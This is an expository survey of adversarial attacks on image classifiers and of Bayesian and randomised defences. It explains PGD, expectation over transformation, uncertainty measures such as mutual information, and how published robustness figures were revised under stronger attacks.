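# Bayesian and randomised defences against adversarial images: uncertainty, masks and how they are tested

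## Adversarial images, random classifiers and measures of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint, carefully computed pattern is added. Researchers described this weakness in deep networks in 2013. They have proposed many defences since, most of which failed under serious attack.

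Some defences against adversarial images use randomness or uncertainty. A randomised defence draws new weights, noise or masks each time it classifies an image, in the hope that an attacker cannot tailor an image to a classifier that keeps changing. A Bayesian defence uses a distribution of plausible networks instead of a single network, and averages their predictions or treats their disagreement as a warning. The two overlap, since the usual way to use such a distribution is to draw networks from it at random. A stochastic classifier's output for a fixed input depends on a random draw, while a deterministic classifier always returns the same output. Any claim about what randomness has achieved needs a deterministic network for comparison.

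### Perturbation budgets and projected gradient descent

An attacker who starts from an image $x$ may submit any image $x'$ with $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$, where $D$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ is the usual symbol for the perturbation budget. Most of the literature uses the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this distance, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ distance measures the overall length of the change, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The $\ell_0$ distance counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. In a patch attack, the budget is an area that the attacker may fill with anything.

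Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that $\ell_p$ limits match real threats poorly. They still use these limits because a classifier that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although resistance to the small change does not guarantee any wider robustness.

Given a budget, finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. A network with weights θ has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step: it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and shifts each value by the full ε in whichever direction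 raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each component, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. Π is projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest permitted one. The method increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, all on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps in one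 direction would change a pixel value by 14, so projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

PGD can miss an adversarial example that exists, because it may stop at a poor local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from deterministic networks, where the gradient is a usable guide. A single gradient from a stochastic classifier reflects one random draw and may point the wrong way for the next.

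### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The same procedure yields a defence. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made against the current network, and Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For each batch of images, one runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. This is justified because, under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Mądry and colleagues admit that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, and rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

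In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training made a wide residual network more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images, where it reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Some papers count only the images the network classified correctly before the attack, which makes the figure higher. The choice of attack matters more. An image may still be classified correctly because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the attack missed one. Robust accuracy counts both cases the same way, so it is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

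Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The literature synthesis *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers applied it to more than fifty defended models and often found robustness overstated by more than ten percentage points.

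The choice of attack also affects the measured accuracy of networks that are not considered broken. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. One wide residual network kept 48.4% accuracy under hundred-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a smaller transformer kept 46.0% and 43.1%. The residual network's lead under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, where the difference of seven images in a sample of 1,000 is better read as a tie.

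*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists at 8/255. Their average accuracy was 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture. A Bayesian or randomised defence that reports 50% at this budget should be compared with these deterministic models, however badly its own undefended baseline performed.

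### What the attacker wants and knows

A robust accuracy also needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and may try, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The perturbation budget is the main item under capabilities. The goal of an untargeted attack is any wrong label, while that of a targeted attack is a particular label the attacker chooses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because they did not consider mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman a very meaningful failure.

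If a model reports its own uncertainty, an attacker can target that as well as its predictions. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) construct attacks that push a chosen prediction towards a chosen value, and others that reshape the whole predictive distribution, which can make a model falsely confident or falsely unsure. Testing a defence only against attacks that cause wrong labels does not show whether it resists attacks on its uncertainty.

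Three levels of attacker knowledge are common. With full knowledge, or white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence, and can compute gradients through all of it. In a transfer attack, the attacker does not have the target network, so they attack a substitute and submit the resulting images in the hope that these also fool the target. An attacker with only query access can submit images and observe the outputs, which may be all the class probabilities or just a label. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can still estimate gradients by comparing the outputs for slightly different images.

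Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge of the network matters. They attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using seven-step PGD with a fixed perturbation budget, and varied only the source of the gradients. Accuracy was 50.0% with gradients from the network itself, 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained on ordinary images, just below the 87.3% on clean images. Someone who ran only the last of these attacks would have concluded that the network was nearly immune.

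Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. They also want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. An off-the-shelf attack may fail for reasons that have little to do with security. The most common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. (This is unrelated to masks on pixels or weights.) One symptom that Athalye and colleagues list is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. This should not happen, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.

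"Full knowledge" is ambiguous when a classifier draws random numbers. The attacker may know only the distribution of the draws, for instance that the defence drops each pixel with probability one half, or may also know the actual draw, such as which pixels the defence will drop this time. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution but not the draw. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) similarly assumes that an attacker who can only query the classifier knows the type of randomness but not the numbers drawn.

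Carlini and colleagues think it is fair for the defender to keep the random draw secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

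An attacker who knows the random draw faces a deterministic network and can run PGD on it without modification. An attacker who knows only the distribution needs a change to the image that works across most draws, and typically looks for one by averaging over many of them. Comparing the two cases helps to show how much of a defence's robustness comes from unpredictability. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) usually withholds the random number generator's state from the attacker, but fixes the seed in some tests to find out whether randomisation or another part of the defence produces the effect. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, do the same for three published defences, and also consider attackers who submit one image repeatedly.

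A stochastic classifier can be right about an image on one draw and wrong on the next, so the threat model must also specify how many errors count as a successful attack. A single error may be enough for someone trying to get past a filter. In part of their testing, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Robust accuracy can differ widely between these two rules, even for the same network and the same altered images.

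### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training images about equally well and would disagree about images unlike them. A Bayesian neural network keeps these alternatives in play. It begins with a prior distribution $p(w)$ over the weights, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ into a posterior distribution, $p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for an image $x$ is an average over the posterior:

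$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y\mid x,w_t).$$

We cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a neural network, so the sum on the right approximates it using $T$ networks drawn from the posterior. The remaining difficulty is drawing those networks.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and takes its successive positions as samples, whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to bring the joint distribution as close to the posterior as possible. Monte Carlo dropout uses a network trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. It keeps dropout active at test time and averages the results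 of several random passes.

Which of these methods people use depends largely on how much computation and memory they need. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and they report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts the method's practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters. The networks in the ImageNet comparison of PGD with AutoAttack are far larger, with roughly 69 million parameters in the wide residual network and 26 million in the transformer. The best-known mean-field method is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). It stores a mean and a variance for every weight, so it has twice as many parameters as the ordinary network,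 as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Dropout adds no parameters. Gal and Ghahramani argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) that it approximates Bayesian inference, and anyone who already has a dropout network can apply their method without retraining.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the approximate methods that need less computation give different predictive distributions from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Deep ensembles, which are several networks trained separately from different starting points, came closer to it than standard variational inference did. The uncertainty a paper reports for a network is thus the disagreement among the networks that one particular approximation produces. How well Monte Carlo dropout withstands an attack does not by itself show how well Bayesian inference would.

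A Bayesian network can be a stochastic or a deterministic classifier, depending on how its predictions are averaged. The exact average over the posterior would be a fixed function of the image. A system that instead averages a finite number of fresh draws for each image is random, though less so as the number of draws grows. A system that draws ten networks once, stores them and uses the same ten for every image is a deterministic ensemble, and an attacker with full knowledge can differentiate through it. Two papers that appear to test the same Bayesian network may therefore give the attacker quite different problems.

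### Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information

To turn disagreement into a number, most work in this area uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. With sampled networks there are two natural ways to apply it. One can average the predictions and take the entropy of the average, which is the predictive entropy. Or one can take the entropy of each network's prediction and average those, which gives the expected entropy. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the weights. In the sampled form that Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use,

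$$I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y\mid x,w_t)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\left[p(y\mid x,w_t)\right].$$

The mutual information measures how much one would learn about the weights, on average, from the true label of this image. If all plausible networks already agree, learning the label does not help identify which of them is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) uses the same equation to divide total uncertainty into two parts. The expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data and cannot be removed by training, like the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

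Two classes and two sampled networks are enough to show the difference. All values use natural logarithms.

| First network | Second network | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

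When both networks output (0.5, 0.5), as they might for a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of their average output, is ln 2, or about 0.693. Each network's own entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information, which is the difference, is zero. When one network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average output and predictive entropy are the same as before. But each network is nearly certain, with an entropy of −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.637. Predictive entropy alone cannot separate these cases, and a defence that used it to detect adversarial images would also flag images that are merely ambiguous.

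The bottom row is the difficult case for a defender, because both measures are low when an altered image makes every sampled network confident of the same wrong class. Smith and Gal point out that the mutual information cannot exceed the predictive entropy, since entropies are never negative. An attack that pushes the averaged prediction towards certainty therefore lowers the upper bound on mutual information, whether or not the attacker intended it.

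The estimate also depends on the number of sampled networks, $T$. It cannot exceed $\ln T$, so two networks give at most 0.693, even on a problem with a thousand classes. A threshold chosen for one value of $T$ may not suit another.

Some papers measure disagreement by the variance of the sampled probabilities. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may be why the two tend to behave alike. For a single class, the variance splits in the same way as the entropy. For the two confident, opposed networks, the total of 0.25 is made up of 0.0099 from the individual predictions and 0.2401 from their disagreement. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) favours the variance and collects objections to mutual information. Mutual information does not peak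 under complete ignorance, for example, and existing estimators of it perform almost at random when the data are appreciably noisy. These objections are a reason to read "epistemic uncertainty" in an experiment as the name of a particular calculation.

### Where masks act and what they are for

A mask is an array, usually of ones and zeros, that marks which elements a system keeps, removes or alters. A random mask is drawn without using uncertainty or what the network has learned about the image. A learned mask, or a learned distribution over masks, is produced by training.

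A mask on pixels has the shape of the image. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined drops pixels at random and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. A mask can also act on activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer of a network to the next. Stochastic activation pruning, another defence they examined, zeroes randomly selected activations and scales up the rest. The selection probabilities depend on the size of each activation, and hence on the image, so these masks are not random masks in the strict sense, although they are not learned in training either.

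A mask on the weights removes connections, and DropConnect, a variant of dropout, removes them individually. Ordinary dropout can be described as a mask on either activations or weights. Gal and Ghahramani write the random weight matrix of layer $i$ as $\mathbf{W}_i = \mathbf{M}_i\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{z}_i)$, where $\mathbf{M}_i$ is a fixed matrix and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a vector of random zeros and ones. A zero in position $j$ switches off unit $j$ of the layer below, which has the same effect as setting column $j$ of the weight matrix to zero. A network with randomly switched-off units can therefore be treated as a draw from a distribution over weights.

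Masks applied in the same place can serve different purposes. A defender may want to remove what the attacker changed, for instance by covering the part of the image that holds an adversarial patch, or to make the target unpredictable, so that an attack computed against one masked network fails against the next. Dropping pixels at random does some of both. Dropping the same pixels every time separates these effects, because it keeps any protection that comes from deleting altered pixels but removes the unpredictability.

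Attackers can also use masks to choose which parts of an image to alter. In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) train a network that gives each pixel in an image a probability of selection. They draw a binary mask from these probabilities and alter only the selected pixels. The training objective rewards masks that select regions where the target classifier has high mutual information and where the alterations cause errors, and it penalises masks that cover too much of the image. A defence could also use a learned pixel mask based on uncertainty, but its aim would be to keep accuracy under attack high rather than to lower it.

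## Computing an attack on a classifier whose output is random

Let $r$ stand for the weights, noise or mask that a stochastic classifier draws on one run, and $f(x; r)$ for the class probabilities it returns for image $x$. PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and this gradient changes with $r$. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over the defence's random draws before each step.

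At step $t$ the attacker has the altered image $x^t$ and draws $m$ values $r_1, \dots, r_m$ from the distribution that the defence uses. For each value they run the classifier, compute the loss on the true label and trace it back to the pixels. They average the $m$ gradients and take an ordinary PGD step:

$$g^t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\left(f(x^t; r_j), y\right), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g^t)\right).$$

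For the next step the tester draws $m$ new values. An attack of $k$ steps therefore requires $k \times m$ gradient computations. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) use this number to measure an attack's strength in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. After the last step, the tester gives the finished image to the defence, which draws its own values.

### The loss of the mean and the mean of the losses

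The formula above raises the mean of the losses. But many random defences, Bayesian networks among them, average their predicted probabilities over several draws and return the class with the highest average. Against such a classifier the attacker should raise the loss of the mean prediction. If $p_j$ is the probability that draw $j$ gives the true class, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the two objectives are

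$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} -\ln p_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} p_j\right).$$

The first is never smaller than the second, because $-\ln$ is convex. This would be harmless if both ranked perturbations in the same order, but they need not. Take two classes, two equally likely draws and two perturbations within the budget:

| Perturbation | True-class probability on each draw | Mean of the losses | Mean probability | Loss of the mean | Averaged prediction |
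|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.999 and 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 | correct |
| Y | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises the mean loss picks X, but the averaged classifier still classifies the image correctly. X has the higher mean loss because cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the loss of about 3.0 on the second draw outweighs the fact that X barely affects the first. Y is also the better attack on a defence that classifies from a single draw, since it causes an error on both draws and X on only one.

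The same bias appears in the gradients. A logit is a network's score for a class before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, let $z_j$ be the true class's logit minus the other's on draw $j$. Each draw contributes a direction $\nabla_x z_j$, and the objectives differ only in how they weight these directions. The mean of the losses weights each direction by $1-p_j$, which at X is 0.001 for the draw that is still right and 0.95 for the draw that is already wrong. The loss of the mean uses weights proportional to $p_j(1-p_j)$. This still gives the second draw about 48 times the weight of the first, because softmax is nearly flat when one class's probability is close to 1. If the attacker instead averages the logits and raises the wrong class's average relative to the right one's, both draws count equally.

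In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found this order in practice against a defence that averages probabilities over random image transformations. Of the four objectives they compared, the mean of the losses gave the weakest attack, cross-entropy on the mean probabilities gave a stronger one, and the two objectives built on mean logits gave the strongest.

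Papers use the name EOT for several different objectives. Athalye and colleagues write their objective as the expected output of the classifier, while Sitawarin and colleagues treat the mean of the losses as the standard method. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, use the name for the gradient of the loss on the mean logits. "PGD with EOT" in a table of results therefore doesn't show which objective the attacker used, and the difference can be large when a defence's outputs vary a lot between draws.

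The tester also has to choose how many draws the defence averages. Hill and colleagues treat the exact average over all draws as the classifier under test. Their own defence cleans an image by a long random sampling process, and they found many images whose label varied from run to run with about 10 draws but was consistently right with about 150. A tester who used 10 draws could therefore mistake an unlucky sample for a successful attack. Testing with 150 draws suits a system that will average 150 in use, but a system that will classify from one draw will make those unlucky errors in use, so its robust accuracy should include them.

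### Breaking random defences with and without averaging

Athalye and colleagues made EOT the standard tool by breaking defences whose designers had tested them without it, or with a poor substitute. One such defence enlarged a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size, then randomly padded it with zeros to 331 pixels. Its designers' attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and paddings and overfitted to them, so the defence still classified 32.8% of the originally correct images correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns throughout the attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of about 8/255, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten trials out of ten.

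Stochastic activation pruning had been tested only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and fixed a numerical fault that made some gradients explode. Their attack cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% when each pixel could change by up to about 4/255, and to 0% at about 8/255.

Gao and colleagues tested whether averaging had made the difference by rerunning five published attacks, each of which had originally succeeded on every image. They used the original code with one random draw per step, and otherwise changed only settings such as the number and size of the steps.

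| Defence | Gradient computations, original attack | Gradient computations, one draw per step | Success with one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

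Against activation pruning, an attack using 500 gradient computations matched the original attack, which used 5,000. The original attackers were not trying to minimise computation, however, so the tenfold reduction does not measure how much averaging they had needed. Only three of the five defences are random classifiers, and all three were broken without averaging. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains that the discontinuous activation keeps only the largest values in a layer and involves no randomness; the earlier attackers had added noise around the image themselves to get a usable gradient. The remaining defence is a detector, which flags images whose classification is suspiciously stable under noise.

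Ordinary PGD can break randomised defences because it in effect averages over its steps. Each step uses a fresh draw, and when the steps are small the image hardly changes between draws, so the errors partly cancel. Gao and colleagues show this with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Fifty steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both fooled it on every image, and both succeeded 99.0% of the time when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. With one draw per step, PGD works better when the steps are small, and the attack on random cropping succeeded only after Gao and colleagues cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. If a defence withstands PGD with one draw per step and a large step size, the attack may simply have been badly tuned.

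Averaging over several draws starts to help when the draws differ more. Gao and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the predictions. With a noise level of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, PGD with one draw per step did well when given more steps. At 0.5, a targeted attack of 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each, which takes the same amount of computation.

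Sitawarin and colleagues cite a bound that partly explains this. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ noisy gradient steps is of order $1/T + s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient. When $s$ is small, the first term dominates and averaging achieves little. When $s$ is large, averaging $m$ draws divides the second term by $\sqrt{m}$, but so does taking $m$ times as many steps, so by this bound averaging has no advantage for the same amount of computation. However, the bound applies to attacks that use the gradient itself, and these attacks keep only its sign. This discards the sizes that would let errors cancel across steps, which may be why averaging still did better at the higher noise level.

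### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of distortions to an image in random order, including blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression. Its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues found two faults in earlier attacks on such defences.

Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful derivative, so its designers attacked it using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. BPDA runs the true transformation forwards but computes the gradient through a differentiable stand-in. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used trained stand-ins for most of the transformations, but 25.2% when it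 used exact gradients wherever they exist. Even crudely assuming that every transformation leaves the image unchanged gave a stronger attack than the trained stand-ins, reducing accuracy to 36.5%. The stand-ins did poorly partly because each pixel in their output depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop can move a pixel much further across a 224-pixel image.

To study the other fault on its own, they built a defence of this type using only differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. They attacked each image once, classified the result ten times with new random draws, and averaged the accuracy. The attack budgets were 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

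| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, standard version with ten draws | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT, mean of the losses | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Their attack still averages over draws, but it averages logits instead of losses. It also halves the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, which leaves more weight on the skip connections. Finally, it replaces plain PGD steps with an optimiser that combines several momentum terms. All three changes make the attack less sensitive to noise in the gradients. The new optimiser alone brought Imagenette accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum brought it to 51%. The attack also needed many steps, and accuracy was still falling after a thousand.

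An adversarially trained deterministic network kept 37.1% accuracy under attack on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10. The random defence is weaker than that network on both datasets and far weaker on Imagenette, where standard EOT would have made it look almost twice as robust as the network. Averaging was needed against this defence, but averaging alone would have overstated its accuracy by more than sixty points on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack changed the figure by only four points.

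Averaging gradients over draws of the defence's randomness doesn't help when the loss changes erratically between nearly identical images. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) therefore also average gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image. They tested ten-step PGD on four defences that add random noise inside the network. Against one of these, Parametric Noise Injection, accuracy was 50.6% with neither kind of averaging, 49.1% with 16 draws, 48.7% with 16 noisy copies and 34.8% with both. The combined attack also reduced accuracy the most on the other three defences. Part of its advantage may come from extra computation alone, since it computes 256 gradients per step and the other attacks compute at most 16.

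### AutoAttack's random version and the signs of gradient masking

AutoAttack's version for random defences drops Square Attack and the search for the smallest change. It keeps the two forms of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between logits. Each averages over 20 draws per step by default.

Sitawarin and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt that a result from the random version of AutoAttack is as reliable as one from the standard version is for a deterministic network. On Imagenette, the random version reduced their defence's accuracy only to 88.6%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. They attribute part of the failure to the fact that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. This is enough against a deterministic network, but a random one may have made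 the error because of an unlucky draw and may classify the same image correctly next time. Even when they counted one error at any point during the attack as a success, accuracy was 83.8% under the random version and 77.3% under the standard one.

A tester can look for signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than the defence's strength. Besides black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, Athalye and colleagues list four:

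- a single large step does better than many small ones;
- accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit;
- random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a much larger budget does not produce many more errors.

They warn that the list may not catch every case of gradient masking. The sampling test also needs care when the classifier is random, because each of the 100,000 trial images gets a new draw, and some draws will cause errors by themselves. Any image found this way should be classified again on fresh draws before it counts as adversarial.

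### Fixing the random draw in a diffusion defence

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Noise enters at many points, so two runs on the same image can give noticeably different results. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, was originally reported to have 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites two later evaluations that measured about 46% accuracy for diffusion purification.

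Liu and Wei separated the effect of randomness from that of purification by fixing the noise so that the attacker and the defence used the same draw. With fresh noise and a budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. With fixed noise it was 23.7%, although clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5% under an attack that used BPDA.

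They argue that EOT is best understood as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average of many networks and then attacks a single one. The perturbations that PGD found for two different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw to 0.17. They attribute the difference between the results on fixed and fresh draws to gradient masking.

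The experiment does not support quite so strong a conclusion. In the fixed test the attacker knows the draw, whereas a defence that makes new draws for every image can reasonably keep them secret. If no single perturbation fools the purifier on most draws, its unpredictability hinders an attacker with one attempt, however good the gradients are. The low correlations do not show whether such a perturbation exists, since one that works on many draws need not resemble the best one for any particular draw. The later results near 46% do show that part of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. The 23.7% is an upper limit on what purification achieves without unpredictability, and is about half of what Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under twenty-step PGD at the same budget.

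### A network of oscillators

In September 2026 Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, described a classifier made of oscillators, rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into line. The oscillators start from random states, which makes the output random. The network learns first by predicting one altered view of an image from another and then from labels, and it never sees an adversarial example in training. These are its results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

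| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack, using queries only | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 draws | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack's random version, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| Transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50, 100-step PGD | 70.59% |

The 76.63% is higher than the 75.28% of the most robust model on RobustBench, but that model was tested against the standard set of four attacks. Habibi and colleagues treat such comparisons as context only, but they claim a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier random defence, DiffPure, at 71.29%. DiffPure's figure predates the stronger attacks on diffusion purification, so the claimed lead relies on an older, weaker test of DiffPure.

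Two results are consistent with the gradients being informative. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, did worse than AutoAttack, and PGD did a little better with more steps. The transfer attack is evidence against this. Its images were computed against an ordinary ResNet-50, without any knowledge of the oscillators, yet they fooled the network more often than AutoAttack did with full access. Habibi and colleagues therefore do not call 76.63% a worst case, and write that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

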